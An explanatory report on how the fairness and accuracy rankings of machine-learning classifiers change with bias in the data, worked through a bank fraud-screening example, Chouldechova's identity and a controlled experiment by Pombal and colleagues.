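# How the fairness and accuracy rankings of learning algorithms change with the bias in the data

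## Classifiers, group error rates and rankings on two measures

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning classifiers to screen people. A classifier is a rule that uses the facts on file about a person to sort them into one of two classes, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". Developers create a classifier by running a learning algorithm, or learner, on past cases with known outcomes. Different learners make different mistakes on the same data, so an organisation will often try several and keep the one that looks most accurate and fair. Controlled experiments have found that which learner does best can change with the bias in the data. This section explains the terms needed to follow those experiments, using the example of a bank that screens online applications for accounts.

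*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) describes account-opening fraud roughly as follows. Someone applies with a stolen or invented identity, gets the account and runs its credit line up to the limit, and the bank bears the loss. To prevent this, the bank runs a classifier on every application and refuses the ones it flags. A false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank turns away, and a false negative is a fraudster who gets an account. False positives are serious too, because holding a bank account is a basic right in the European Union, as *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) points out.

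### From a table to a score

The bank's records form a table with one row per application. One column holds the label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate application. The other columns hold features, such as whether the phone number is valid or how many recent applications came from the same postcode. All the learners below give a new row a score between 0 and 1, which can be read, with some caution, as a probability of fraud. In their ordinary form they are fairness-blind, meaning they are trained only for predictive performance.

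Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training finds the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. Suppose the constant is −5, an invalid phone number adds 1.5 and a burst of applications from the same postcode adds 1.2. An application with neither warning sign scores 0.7%, while one with both has z = −2.3 and scores about 9%. The invalid phone number always adds 1.5 to z, whatever else the form contains, unless the developer builds a combined feature by hand.

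A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. The training algorithm starts with all the rows, finds the feature and cut-off that best separate fraudulent from honest applications, splits the rows there, and repeats this within each part until the parts get too small or the tree too deep. A new application's score is the share of fraud among the training rows at the end of its branch. If 36 of the 400 rows there were fraudulent, every applicant who lands there scores 9%. A test far down the tree applies only to the applicants who reach it, so an invalid phone number can count heavily for some and not at all for others. Single trees are unstable because changing a few training rows can change a test near the top and, with it, everything below.

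A random forest reduces this by averaging the scores of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree trains on its own random resample of the rows, and at every split the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features. The trees therefore make partly different errors, which partly cancel in the average.

Gradient-boosted trees also combine many trees, but the algorithm builds them one after another. It starts by giving everybody the same score. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the score, and repeats the process with the next tree. The final score goes through the same squeezing formula as in logistic regression. XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for this, differ mostly in speed and in the order in which they grow each tree's branches.

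A feed-forward neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), arranges units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The last unit applies the squeezing formula. The nonlinear functions let the network fit curved boundaries and combinations of features; without them it would be equivalent to logistic regression. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error, so two runs from different starting weights can produce somewhat different classifiers.

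A tabular foundation model needs no training on the bank's table. Its developers have already trained a large network on many other tables, often synthetic ones. The bank gives the network its labelled applications as context, together with the new ones. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that the network then approximates the probability of each label given the new row and all the labelled rows, in a single forward pass and without changing its weights. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, a company that builds such models, reports that they outperform gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks, where training and test rows come from the same distribution. In the company's own tests, however, tuned neural networks did better on large tables and on tables where the test rows are later in time than the training rows. A bank's fraud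 records tend to be large and ordered in time. The obstacle may be size rather than time order, since the company's model matched the neural networks on the time-ordered tables when the company excluded those above 100,000 rows.

The bank turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and refusing every application that scores at or above it. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also turns away more honest people. Each learner yields one classifier per threshold, and more if the developer also varies its hyperparameters, the settings such as tree depth that are fixed before training. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved that the best attainable combinations of a decision maker's utility and group fairness come from applying thresholds to the probability, and that these thresholds can differ between groups. For some fairness measures, the optimal rule selects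 people with lower probabilities over people with higher ones. Pombal and colleagues used one threshold for both groups.

### Error rates in two groups

Group fairness compares the classifier's errors across groups that a protected attribute defines, such as age or sex. Take 10,000 older and 10,000 younger applicants, with invented numbers:

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, refused (true positives) | 90 | 25 |
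| Fraudulent, accepted (false negatives) | 60 | 25 |
| Honest, refused (false positives) | 788 | 199 |
| Honest, accepted (true negatives) | 9,062 | 9,751 |
| Prevalence (share of fraud) | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 8% | 2% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 40% | 50% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 60% | 50% |
| Precision | 10.3% | 11.2% |
| Share refused | 8.8% | 2.2% |

The FPR is the share of honest applicants whom the bank refuses (788 of 9,850 among older people). The FNR is the share of fraudsters whom the bank accepts (60 of 150 in the same group), and the TPR is one minus the FNR. Precision is the share of refused applicants who are fraudsters (90 of 878 among older people).

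Predictive equality requires equal FPRs. The classifier fails this test because it is four times as likely to refuse an honest older applicant as an honest younger one. Equality of opportunity requires equal TPRs. The name suits settings where a positive prediction benefits the person, such as a loan offer. At the bank, it means catching the same share of fraud in each group, but the classifier catches 60% in one and 50% in the other. Equalized odds requires both equal FPRs and equal TPRs. Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive predictions, and the classifier fails this too, with 8.8% against 2.2%. Even a flawless classifier would fail it, because it would refuse only the fraudsters, who make up 1.5% of one group and 0.5% of the other. Jesus and colleagues chose predictive equality for this case because they saw the wrongful refusal of an honest applicant as the harm to avoid.

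Turning a criterion into a number also requires a choice between differences and ratios. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) uses differences. Its equalized-odds gap is the larger of the FPR difference and the TPR difference, which in the example is the TPR difference of 10 percentage points. Jesus and colleagues divide the lowest group FPR by the highest, so that 1 means equality. This ratio is 0.25 in the example, and the corresponding ratio for the TPRs is 0.83. The worse disparity is therefore in the fraud that the bank catches if we use differences, but in the honest people whom it refuses if we use ratios. Ratios react strongly when the rates are small, as false positive rates usually are in fraud screening.

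### The 80% rule

The usual test for these ratios is the 80% rule, under which a ratio of 0.8 or more passes. If the groups keep a fixed order, the ratio can be above or below 1, and the passing range is 0.8 to 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8). Pombal and colleagues marked this range on their plots of FPR and FNR ratios. In the example, the FPR ratio of 0.25 is far outside the range, and the FNR ratio of 0.8 (40% divided by 50%) is exactly at its lower limit.

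The rule comes from American employment law, where its meaning was narrower. Under the guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that handles discrimination at work, enforcers generally treat a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines do not cover age.

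Selection in that text means getting the job. The bank's nearest equivalent is getting the account, which 91.2% of older and 97.8% of younger applicants do. That ratio is 0.93, which comfortably passes the 80% rule, but the same classifier's FPR ratio is 0.25. Applying the rule to error rates therefore makes it a much more demanding test, and the guidelines' legal authority does not extend to that use. That authority is also in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), although they were still in effect then. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final action to rescind their interpretive parts for November 2026. The 0.8 figure is still a convenient reference line on a plot, but little more.

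### Performance when fraud is rare

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and it is close to useless for judging fraud classifiers. In the example, 200 of the 20,000 applicants are fraudsters. That is 1%, about the rate in the real data that Pombal and colleagues used. A classifier that accepts everybody stops no fraud but is right 99% of the time. The classifier in the table stops 115 of the 200 frauds, but its accuracy is lower, at 94.6% (18,928 correct decisions).

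Fraud researchers instead fix the FPR and compare TPRs. They set the threshold at the score that 5% of honest applicants reach, and count what share of frauds also reach it. Pombal and colleagues took the 5% ceiling from the bank's business requirements. Honest applicants whom the bank refuses may take their business elsewhere, and beyond some point those losses outweigh the fraud prevented. Fixing the FPR also makes learners comparable, since any learner can raise its TPR by lowering its threshold. The example classifier has an overall FPR of almost exactly 5% and a TPR of 57.5%.

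Fraud is so rare in the example that, even with a 5% ceiling on the FPR, about nine in ten refusals (987 of 1,102) go to honest people. The ceiling also applies to all applicants together, so the FPR could still be 8% in one group and 2% in another. And it picks out a single point on the ROC curve, the plot of TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. The area under that curve, the AUC, summarises all thresholds and is the chance that a random fraudulent application scores higher than a random honest one. Two learners' curves can cross, so the one with the higher TPR at a 5% FPR may have the lower TPR at 1%.

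### Ranking learners on two measures

With one measure of performance and one of fairness, each learner becomes a point on a plane. One learner dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The learners that no other dominates form the Pareto front. Consider three invented learners:

| Learner | TPR at 5% FPR | FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|
| P | 58% | 0.40 |
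| Q | 52% | 0.75 |
| R | 50% | 0.60 |

Q dominates R, so nobody who cares about these two measures has a reason to pick R. P catches more fraud but Q treats the groups more equally, so neither dominates the other and both are on the front. Which is better depends on whether the bank thinks a gain of 0.35 in the ratio is worth losing 6 points of TPR. If it requires a ratio of at least 0.7, Q is the choice. If it only wants to stop fraud, P is the choice. If it insists on the 80% rule, no classifier qualifies. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022) show in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* that dominance is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, and that choosing between such a pair requires further assumptions.

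When ranks are averaged, the comparison between two classifiers can depend on a third. With only P and Q, each has one first place and one second, so they tie. Adding R, a learner that no sensible bank would deploy, moves P down to third on the FPR ratio while Q keeps its places, so Q wins with an average rank of 1.5 against P's 2. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same defect in the rank-based tests common in machine learning, and they recommend methods that allow two classifiers to remain incomparable.

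Real results have this shape too. Kenfack and colleagues ran six fairness-blind learners on 120 prediction tasks from US census survey data, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. These tasks are far less lopsided than fraud, so accuracy is a reasonable measure for them. TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5 are tabular foundation models, and k-nearest neighbours classifies each case by the labels of the most similar training cases. The averages were as follows, with smaller gaps being fairer:

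| Learner | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equality of opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.771 | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.096 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| Random forest | 0.745 | 0.113 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.716 | 0.106 | 0.139 | 0.093 |

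On accuracy and equalized odds, the front has two members, TabICLv2 and logistic regression. When demographic parity replaces equalized odds, the random forest and k-nearest neighbours join them. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) argues for judging several fairness criteria together instead of one at a time, which is reasonable, but every extra measure makes dominance harder. When all four columns are used, every learner except TabPFNv2.5 is on the front, five of the six.

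The learners' average fairness gaps in this table differ by at most 0.015, while the standard deviations that Kenfack and colleagues report with them are around 0.1, so the averages can't establish a consistent difference between the learners. A task-by-task comparison might still find one, because all six learners were run on the same tasks.

Wilms and Heitz use the term Pareto frontier for the best that any conceivable decision rule could achieve. This frontier depends on the population, the utilities and the fairness measure, but not on the technology. A trained learner can at most reach it. If the population changes, the frontier moves for every learner at once, but that doesn't determine which learner then comes closest to it.

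A rank reversal occurs when a change in the dataset or its bias changes which of two learners is ahead. On a single measure, this means that Q, for example, catches more fraud than R on one dataset and less on another. On two measures, a reversal can be complete or partial. Suppose that on a second dataset R reaches a TPR of 54% with a ratio of 0.70, while Q reaches 51% and 0.55. R now dominates Q, so the reversal is complete. If Q instead keeps its ratio of 0.75, only the order on TPR has reversed, and Q no longer dominates R but neither does R dominate Q. Jansen and colleagues treat both kinds of reversal as ordinary risks of comparing classifiers, and they add that a different sample of datasets can produce a different order by chance alone. To attribute a reversal to bias in the data, an experimenter therefore has to change the bias deliberately, hold everything else constant, and repeat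 the experiment often enough to rule out chance.

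## Kinds of bias in data and their effect on group error rates

An experimenter has to define the bias in a dataset before changing it. Pombal and colleagues wrote definitions for this purpose, using X for the features, Y for the label and Z for the protected attribute. P[Y] is the distribution of labels among all applicants, and P[Y ∣ Z] is the distribution within one group.

### Prevalence and separability

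The broadest condition covers any dependence on the protected attribute. Features and labels, taken together, are distributed differently within a group than in the whole population:

P[X, Y] ≠ P[X, Y ∣ Z]

The sign ≠ means a statistically significant difference. In a dataset of 500,000 applications, even tiny differences are significant, so almost any large real dataset will meet this condition. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, a companion paper (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), adds that the dependence only creates the potential for an unfair classifier.

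Prevalence disparity is narrower. The share of positive labels differs between groups:

P[Y] ≠ P[Y ∣ Z]

Jesus and colleagues based their public datasets on real bank data in which about 2% of applications from people over 50 were fraudulent, compared with 1% of the rest. They attribute the difference to fraudsters preferring to pose as older people, because banks give older customers larger credit lines.

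Separability disparity concerns the features. Among applicants with the same label, the features are distributed differently from group to group:

P[X ∣ Y] ≠ P[X ∣ Y, Z]

Suppose fraudsters who pose as older people tend to use fake email addresses, while other fraudsters use real ones. A feature that estimates whether an address is fake then exposes much of the fraud in the older group and very little in the younger one, even if both groups have the same fraud rate.

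The formula for separability disparity covers more cases than the name suggests. If older applicants, honest and fraudulent alike, took two minutes longer to fill in the form, the formula would hold, but the time taken would separate fraud from honesty equally well in both groups. Jesus and colleagues give an even broader formula, the broad condition above, which a difference in prevalence alone would satisfy. This report uses the term to mean that the features separate positives from negatives better in one group than in the other.

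Taken literally, the formulas for prevalence and separability disparity together cover every way a table of records can depend on the group. The joint distribution within a group is a product, P[X, Y ∣ Z] = P[Y ∣ Z] × P[X ∣ Y, Z], so it can vary with Z only if at least one of the factors does. Any other bias that shows up in the records must therefore appear as a difference between groups in prevalence, in the features, or in both.

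### Group size and differences between training and test data

With N groups, there is a group-size disparity if some group's share of the data is not 1/N:

P[Z = z] ≠ 1/N

Pombal and colleagues call a difference in group size an extension rather than a bias condition, because a group can be small without its data differing in any other way. But error rates measured on few people are erratic. If a test set has 1,000 applicants from the smaller group and 1% of them are fraudsters, the group's TPR is calculated from ten people, and catching one more raises it by 10 percentage points.

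A group can have a high error rate because it is under-represented in the data or because its features are uninformative (low separability), and the remedies differ. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) splits a classifier's expected error into three parts: its average deviation from the best possible prediction, its variation from one training sample to another, and the error that even the best possible prediction would make. Under-representation can affect only the first two, so collecting more rows from the group may help. Low separability raises the third, and more rows of the same kind won't reduce it. The paper cites a chest X-ray study in which classifiers did worse on women for some diseases even when the training data came only from women, possibly because breast tissue partly obscures the image. To tell the two causes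 apart, one can add data from the group step by step and see whether its error keeps falling.

Under-representation does not necessarily cause harm if the same decision rule is best for everyone. In an Alzheimer's study by members of the same team, increasing the share of women in a training set of fixed size slightly improved results for both women and men.

The other extension is a difference between the bias conditions (BC) in the training data and those in the test data:

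BC(train) ≠ BC(test)

One of Jesus and colleagues' datasets has fraud rates of 1.7% and 0.3% in the two groups during the six training months, and 1.5% in both afterwards. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* replaces "test" in the earlier formula with "deployment". The change matters because a bank that splits its old records at random gets a test set with the same bias as its training set. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), a comment on a study of chest X-ray classifiers, warns that an unfair model may show no disparity on such a test set.

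### Wrong labels and proxies

Label bias separates the records from the truth. If P* describes the recorded labels and P the true ones, the formula is

P*[Y ∣ X, Z] ≠ P[Y ∣ X, Z]

Taken literally, this also covers labels that are wrong equally often in every group, but label bias here means that labels are wrong more often in one group than in another. Pombal and colleagues give the example of cancer diagnoses, which tend to be less accurate for women and for people on lower incomes.

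The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. If they strike completely at random within a group, Petersen and colleagues explain, a learner with enough data may still find the right boundary between the classes, and the classifier will be better than its test results suggest. Systematic errors move the boundary itself. An example is a heart condition that doctors underdiagnose and that mainly affects women. (Petersen and colleagues reserve the term label bias for systematic errors.)

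The harm from systematic errors depends partly on whether the model can distinguish the groups. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report an experiment on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a protected attribute. They relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on clean labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a classifier predicted group membership from the image with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group's losses grew as membership became easier to predict. A model that can't distinguish the groups has to use one rule for everyone, based on mostly correct labels, but a model that can distinguish them can learn the wrong labels as a special rule for the affected group. Jones and Glocker use "subgroup separability"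 for how easily the groups can be distinguished. It differs from separability disparity, which concerns distinguishing positives from negatives within each group.

A proxy can also cause label bias, even when it is recorded correctly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an American health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to measure their need for care. The costs were accurate, but they also reflected unequal access to care, which made them a biased measure of need. As a result, the algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients.

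Features can also be proxies. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, call the general problem measurement bias. Their example is COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending and which treats earlier arrests as a sign of risk. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. In the notation above, this is a difference in P[X ∣ Y, Z].

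### Selective labels

In the selective labels problem, the true outcome is visible only for the people whom the system accepts, so the labelled cases are not a random sample. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused was a fraudster. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants release. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the observed outcome as the true outcome multiplied by an indicator that is 1 if the outcome is visible and 0 if it isn't.

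*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that never exist. A refused applicant either was or wasn't using a stolen identity, even if the bank never finds out which. A refused borrower has no loan to repay, so there is no repayment label to find. Demographic parity can be measured without these labels because it compares only the bank's decisions, which are known for every applicant, while false positive rates and true positive rates require the true labels.

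The example from the previous section, with 10,000 applicants in each group, shows how far the records can drift. The classifier refused 878 older applicants, and 60 of those whom it accepted turned out to be fraudsters. For younger applicants the figures were 224 and 25. The bank can leave the refused applicants out of its next training set or count them all as fraudsters:

| Fraud rate | Older | Younger |
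|---|---|---|
| True | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Among accepted applicants only | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| With every refused applicant counted as fraud | 9.4% | 2.5% |

According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, reusing past refusals as examples of fraud is common. This turns selective labels into label bias, and the false labels build up as each classifier learns from its predecessors' false positives. Omitting the refused applicants avoids these false labels but removes most of the fraud that the old classifier could recognise.

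Without further assumptions, the bank can only set limits on each group's fraud rate. If all the refused applicants were honest, the rates were 0.6% among older people and 0.25% among younger ones. If all were fraudsters, they were 9.4% and 2.5%. These ranges overlap, so the bank can't tell from its records which group has the higher rate. Liu and colleagues work out limits of this kind for the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness, with fairness measured as demographic parity.

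They also show that an exact answer is possible under two conditions. Among people with the same features, acceptance must be unrelated to the outcome, and people with any combination of features must have some chance of acceptance. An analyst can then give extra weight to the accepted people who resemble the refused ones. A bank that refuses everyone above a fixed score breaks the second condition, because it has no accepted applicants above that score to reweight. The problem is smaller in Jesus and colleagues' data, because the bank used only regulatory checks and basic eligibility rules to screen applicants before labelling.

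### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links a group's prevalence to its precision and error rates. Take a group of n applicants with prevalence p. It contains p × n fraudsters, and the classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are p × n × (1 − FNR) true positives. If PPV (positive predictive value) stands for precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying this by the number of true positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × n honest applicants, gives

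FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of fraud in the group, the second is the number of honest people refused for each fraudster caught, and the third is the TPR. For the older applicants in the earlier example, 0.0152 × 8.76 × 0.6 gives the FPR of 8%.

Two invented cases show how different bias conditions work through the equation. Each group has 10,000 applicants:

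| | Case 1, group A | Case 1, group B | Case 2, group A | Case 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| FNR | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Fraudsters caught | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Honest applicants refused | 400 | 200 | 360 | 240 |
| FPR | 4.1% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.4% |

In case 1, the groups differ in the prevalence of fraud. The classifier refuses four honest people for each fraudster it catches in both groups, but it catches twice as many fraudsters in group A as in group B. An honest applicant in group A is therefore about twice as likely to be refused as one in group B.

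In case 2 prevalence is equal, but the features are less informative about group A, and both kinds of error are more common in that group. The classifier refuses nine honest people in group A for each fraudster it catches, compared with four in group B, and it misses a larger share of the fraud in group A.

A prevalence disparity usually changes the FNR too. A learner that has group membership as a feature, or can infer it from other features, gives higher scores to members of the high-prevalence group. More of the group's honest and fraudulent members then score above a common threshold, so the group has a higher FPR and a lower FNR. Pombal and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment, whereas under a separability disparity they found that one group had both the higher FPR and the higher FNR. If the labels are correct, the direction of the gaps can therefore help identify the kind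 of bias.

If prevalence differs, precision, FPR and FNR can't all be equal across groups, except in extreme cases such as a classifier that makes no mistakes. Chouldechova lists three options, each of which lets one of the measures differ. If the bank in case 1 wants equal FPRs and equal precision, the FNR in group A has to rise from 50% to about 75%. Chouldechova found a similarly large increase in FNR in COMPAS data from Florida, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended according to the records. At equal precision, lowering the FPR for Black defendants to that for white defendants would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

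Letting precision differ is often more attractive. If a learner in case 1 has no information about the group, directly or through other features, it might refuse 50% of fraudsters and 3% of honest people in both groups. Precision would be about 25% in group A and 14% in group B, but the error rates would be the same, so a prevalence disparity doesn't by itself make them unequal.

The identity is bookkeeping and holds for logistic regression, a neural network or a coin toss. Prevalence comes from the data and is the same for every learner. Precision and the FNR depend on the learner as well as the data, and this is where rankings can change. Suppose that the classifier in case 1 came from a learner S, and that another learner, T, also refuses 600 honest people on the same data:

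| | S, group A | S, group B | T, group A | T, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters caught | 100 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Honest applicants refused | 400 | 200 | 330 | 270 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| FPR | 4.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.7% |

T's FPR ratio is 0.81 and S's is 0.49, although both classifiers satisfy the identity in both groups. T is fairer on this measure but catches ten fewer fraudsters. The equation doesn't determine whether T would still be fairer if the prevalences were equal and the features were less informative about group A. That depends on how each learner uses the features, so finding out requires an experiment or an analysis of the learners.

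### Whether a real difference in prevalence is a bias

A prevalence disparity can count as bias even when the data are accurate, because Pombal and colleagues' definition requires only a statistical dependence. In *No Fair Lunch*, a paper on medical imaging, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) draw a further distinction between fair and unfair causes of a disparity. Older people have more Alzheimer's disease, and a model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans should use that fact. In a dataset of skin biopsies, by contrast, disease rates may differ by race because some groups have less access to dermatologists and so appear in the data less often or under different circumstances. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used. If the disparity would still exist there, it is probably fair.

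By that guide, the higher fraud rate in older applicants' names is fair, because it will persist as long as larger credit lines attract fraudsters, and a bank that ignored it would probably catch less fraud. But the fraudsters are mostly people of unknown age who use an older person's identity, and honest older applicants are wrongly refused more often as a result. Accurate data can still lead to an unfair burden, so it seems best to use "bias condition" as a neutral description of the data and to argue about fairness separately.

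Jones and colleagues favour fairness measures such as equality of opportunity when the disparity is legitimate, because these measures treat the recorded labels as correct. When the disparity is an artefact that ought to disappear, they favour measures such as demographic parity.

### Identifying a bias from observed data

Anyone with the records can check some of the conditions by counting the groups, comparing the recorded fraud rates, and comparing the features of people with the same recorded label. But they cannot check from the records alone whether those labels are true. Petersen and colleagues write that label biases are "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". As the factorisation above shows, wrong labels can appear in the records only as a difference in prevalence or in the features, and a real difference can look exactly the same.

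Suppose a bank's records contain 200 frauds among 10,000 older applicants and 100 among 10,000 younger ones. All the labels may be correct, in which case fraud is twice as common in the older group. Or both groups may have 100 frauds, and investigators wrongly labelled 100 honest older applicants as fraudsters. If half of the recorded older fraudsters look just like honest applicants, their labels may be wrong, or they may be fraudsters who are good at looking honest, which is a separability disparity.

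Which classifier is better depends on which of the two explanations is true. If the 100 extra labels are wrong, a flawless fraud detector catches only half of the recorded fraud among older people but all of it among younger people, so it looks inaccurate and unfair. A classifier that reproduces the records looks perfectly accurate and fair, even though it refuses 100 honest older people and no honest younger ones. A comparison on the recorded labels would therefore rank the worse classifier first. Checking the identity wouldn't reveal the error, because it holds for both recorded and true labels.

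Jones and colleagues argue that opposing causal explanations can be constructed to fit any dataset equally well. They give pairs of fair and unfair examples for disparities in prevalence, in how a disease appears on a scan, and in how doctors label it. Observational data alone can't distinguish the fair example in a pair from the unfair one. Algorithms designed to detect wrong labels get around this by assuming a particular pattern of error, and they fail if the assumption is false.

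Better evidence has to come from outside the records. Petersen and colleagues recommend consulting experts in the field, comparing the labels with other measures of the same outcome, and obtaining more reliable labels for at least some cases, such as biopsy results for skin disease. A bank could reinvestigate a random sample of recorded frauds in each group. It could also accept a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse and see which turn out to be fraudulent, though this would let some fraud through. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that data publishers state who chose the labels and how they produced them, and flag proxies and labels that depend on individual judgement.

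Pombal and colleagues leave the detection of unknown biases to future research. In their experiment, they add the bias to the data themselves, so they know which group it affects and how strong it is, but the real records they start with may contain other biases.

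## A fraud-detection experiment that changed the bias and held the rest fixed

Pombal and colleagues argued in 2022 that the data and the choice of model act together to make predictions unfair, so a learner that is fair under one kind of bias may be unfair under another. Other researchers have tended to blame only one of the two. To test their argument, Pombal and colleagues made several versions of one set of real bank records, each with a different bias added, and ran the same six learners on every version.

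Pombal and colleagues were building on a smaller experiment. In *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) studied underestimation, where a learner predicts positives for a group less often than the group's labels justify. They found that class imbalance and regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) both contribute to underestimation, and that it got worse as the minority group got smaller. But their data on group differences were entirely synthetic, and Pombal and colleagues wanted to study real applications, more kinds of bias and more learners.

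### The design

The records came from the online portal of a large European bank and covered more than 500,000 applications over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. The team trained the algorithms on the first six months and tested them on the last two, much as a bank would use them in production. Customers and fraudsters change their habits over time, so every version of the data contained some natural drift as well as the bias the team added.

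The team added an invented protected attribute, which put each application in group A or group B, instead of using the applicants' real ages. For one bias, they also added two invented features. The real features never changed, and the labels changed only in the experiments on wrong labels. Inventing the attribute gave the team full control over how group related to fraud. It also meant that in most conditions no other feature could reveal an applicant's group, which matters for some of the results.

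For each condition, the team drew the invented columns at random ten times, giving ten datasets. The six learners were XGBoost, LightGBM, random forests, logistic regression, single decision trees and feed-forward neural networks, all fairness-blind. Each learner had 50 randomly sampled hyperparameter settings, which stayed the same in all experiments. They also trained the models with and without the group column to see whether hiding it made the predictions fairer.

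The team applied one threshold to both groups, set so that the overall false positive rate (FPR) was 5%. At this threshold they measured the true positive rate (TPR), the ratio of group A's FPR to group B's, and the same ratio for the false negative rate. For each learner and each draw, they plotted only the setting with the highest TPR, because a bank interested in performance would deploy that one. The plots show the median, minimum and maximum over the ten draws.

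### Unequal group sizes

The first experiment assigned applicants to groups at random, so membership was unrelated to fraud or to any feature. Group A held 50%, 90% or 99% of the applicants, depending on the version. The 50% version contained no bias and served as the baseline.

On average, both error rates were equal across the groups, whatever their sizes. But results varied more between draws as the imbalance grew, and at 99% some draws produced a classifier that was clearly unfair to one group or the other. The smaller group would then have had only about a dozen frauds in the test months, so a few cases could change its FNR substantially. Hiding the group column could not have changed much, because the column carried no information and chance differences between the groups in the test data remain whether or not the learner sees it.

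A bank has only one dataset, which corresponds to a single draw, so it gets the result of that draw rather than the average. The average therefore doesn't show that small groups are safe.

### A higher fraud rate in one group

Next, the team made fraud two or four times as common in group A as in group B. With equal group sizes and an overall fraud rate of 1%, that means rates of about 1.33% in A and 0.67% in B for the twofold difference, and 1.6% and 0.4% for the fourfold one. They also tried making group A 1% or 99% of the applicants.

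Their hypothesis that the group with more fraud would have higher error rates was half right. Group A had a higher FPR, meaning its honest members were wrongly refused more often, but a lower FNR, meaning its fraudsters got through less often. Every learner followed this pattern, though some had much wider gaps than others.

This is the direction to expect when a learner can detect which group has more fraud. The group column depended only on the fraud label, so an ideal learner in the milder version would give an applicant in group A roughly twice the odds of fraud of an otherwise identical applicant in group B. That learner would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its scores would match the real risk in both groups, and its two error rates would still move in opposite directions. Pombal and colleagues are therefore wrong to take this pattern as a sign that the classifier is uncalibrated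 for the group.

Either hiding the group column or equalising the fraud rates between the groups was enough to balance the error rates. One way to equalise the fraud rates is to discard honest applications from the group with less fraud until the rates match. In the milder version, that would mean discarding about half of group B's honest applications.

Hiding the group column probably worked largely because, in this design, no other column indicated the group, so the learner had nothing to replace it with. In real data, other columns are correlated with protected attributes. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, which used seven public datasets, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) predicted people's sex from the other columns of a well-known census dataset with an AUC of 0.93. If a bank deletes the age column but keeps income and employment status, its learner may still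 be able to infer an applicant's approximate age.

### Bias in only the training or only the test data

The team also planned two versions of the experiment in which only the training data or only the test data had the prevalence disparity (equal group sizes, but twice as much fraud in group A). The aim was to test whether biased training data are enough to make a classifier unfair. The written results cover prevalence disparity as a whole, with no separate finding for either version.

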